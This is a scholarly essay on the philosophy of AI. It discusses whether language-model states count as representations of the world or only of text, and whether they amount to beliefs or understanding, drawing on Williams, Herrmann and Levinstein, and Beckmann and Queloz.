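Some of this disagreement may arise because people use "representation" to mean different things. An episode of the podcast *Brain Inspired*, from The Transmitter (2025), discusses a survey of cognitive scientists by Luis Favela and Edouard Machery, who concluded that the field's use of the term is confused and unclear. They later argued that slightly different uses might be acceptable.

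Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, are also willing to leave Krakauer and Ramsey's question open, because they think it is too early to demand more precision than the evidence supports. Ramsey doesn't want mere causal detectors to count as representations, but they reply that scientists shouldn't give up a line of research because of a disputed philosophical argument. Evidence can also change the philosophy. They note that the success of deep learning led many people to reconsider whether representations must be symbols.

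According to Sprevak and Fallon, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept of representation in AI is fundamentally different from the concepts in cognitive science and in scientific modelling. The concepts differ in what sort of content a representation has, whether it can misrepresent, and how it is used.

If Poth and Schuster are right, we can't support Yetman's thesis just by pointing out that engineers routinely talk about representations. But the engineers' concept could differ from the one in cognitive science and still apply to some of the same states. Yetman tries to show that some states of a network satisfy the cognitive science concept. A researcher therefore has to check each finding against that concept, including whether the state could be wrong and what later layers do with it.

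### The country or the word

Yetman leaves open whether a model's state for France represents the country or only a pattern in text, since it would be a representation either way. It is hard to tell these possibilities apart by intervening on the state, because replacing it with the state for China should have the same effect on the model's answers in either case.

Williams examines one way in which states of a text-only model might be about the world. Two things have a *structural correspondence* if we can pair their parts so that relations among the parts of one match relations among the parts of the other. In an early language model, for example, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly the numbers for "queen". Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found directions in language models along which historical events fall in chronological order.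 The Battle of Waterloo might be at 1.2 along such a direction, the outbreak of the First World War at 2.1 and the first moon landing at 2.7 (these figures are invented).

Williams warns that structural correspondences are very common, so the existence of one doesn't show that a model represents anything. The match could be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For example, people often write about events from the same period together, so the order of events in history will partly match patterns in text. A model that had learned only the patterns in text could still seem to represent that order.

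On the kind of theory Williams considers, the system also has to exploit the correspondence, and doing so has to explain its success at some task. The standard example is the *place cells* in a rat's brain. Each place cell is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations are strongly connected. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal in a maze. The route is good because the connections match the layout of the maze.

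Language models have operations that could exploit relations between their states. Mallory points out that an attention head computes how closely activations line up and makes the result available to later processing. A state in a recurrent network, an older kind of network, might have contained the same relations, but the network had no operation for comparing them.

This still leaves the problem that Williams calls text-boundedness. If a model's only task is to predict text, then matching patterns in text may be enough to explain its success. Suppose many people wrongly wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia. A model trained only to predict what people write would do better by tracking their mistake than by tracking which city is actually the capital.

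The situation may be different for chatbots, because people also rate their answers during training. If the raters prefer "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, an answer's success depends on a fact about Australia and not just on what people tend to write. Williams concludes that text-based models could represent the world, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

A language model's states might also carry information about the world indirectly. A state could correlate with the word "coconut", and the word could correlate with coconuts. Williams sees a serious difficulty with this idea, because people often write about things that are absent, in the past or imaginary.

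Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first circulated in 2023. They argue, as Sprevak and Fallon report, that the representations in language models have intrinsic content. A word on a page means something because of conventions among its users, but on their view a model's states get at least some of their content without conventions or interpreters, and without additional contact with the world through senses and a body. If this is right, Bender and Koller's octopus could have states about coconuts even though it had never come across one.

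Egan would say that whether we take a state to represent the country or the word depends partly on what we are trying to explain. A pattern in text may be enough to explain why a model wrote one word and not another, but to explain why its answers help people find their way around Paris, we will probably have to mention the city itself.

### Beliefs and understanding

Even if a state does represent France, it need not be a belief about France. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions for treating an internal state of a language model as something like a belief. Suppose a state gives each statement a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be true:

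- *Accuracy* requires that the scores are usually right about things the model could be expected to know.
- *Coherence* requires that they fit together. If "Paris is the capital of France" gets 0.9, "Paris is not the capital of France" should get about 0.1.
- *Uniformity* requires that the same state does this job across different subjects, such as geography and medicine.
- *Use* requires that the model relies on the scores when it produces its output.

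Yetman already requires something close to use, but the other conditions go further. A state can carry information about a feature without being accurate, and it can guide a model's verbs without working in the same way for any other subject. Yetman's conditions also don't require representations to be consistent with one another. Sprevak and Fallon describe Shea's argument that we can usually attribute sub-personal representations to parts of a system one at a time. But if we treat the whole system as an agent, its representations have to be coherent in some sense, and it needs a way of keeping them coherent.

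Goldstein and Levinstein add that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have robust internal representations, but they are less sure that the models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained as attempts to reach goals. They consider the evidence from the models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive.

In one experiment, researchers swapped Sonnet 4.5's Spanish state with its French one. The model then identified a Spanish passage as French but continued it in Spanish. If a person did this, we would not know whether to say that she believed the passage was French. This difficulty doesn't arise at the sub-personal level, where we can say that one state guides the model's answers and another guides its writing.

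Beckmann and Queloz are more willing to talk about understanding, but divide it into three tiers. A model has *conceptual understanding* if it has a single feature that connects different appearances of the same thing, such as the name of the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it connects such features to form facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and keeps track of changes. It has *principled understanding* if it stops relying on separate memorised facts and finds a procedure that connects them, as some networks do when they learn arithmetic.

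The first tier adds the least to Yetman's account. A state that meets the four conditions and responds to many different descriptions of a bridge would probably count. The other tiers depend on how a model's representations work together, which tests of a single state can't show. Beckmann and Queloz also think a model's understanding is radically different from a person's because it involves "parallel mechanisms". Claude's method of adding two numbers is an example, since it runs two processes side by side. One could accept that the model represents both numbers and still deny that it understands addition.
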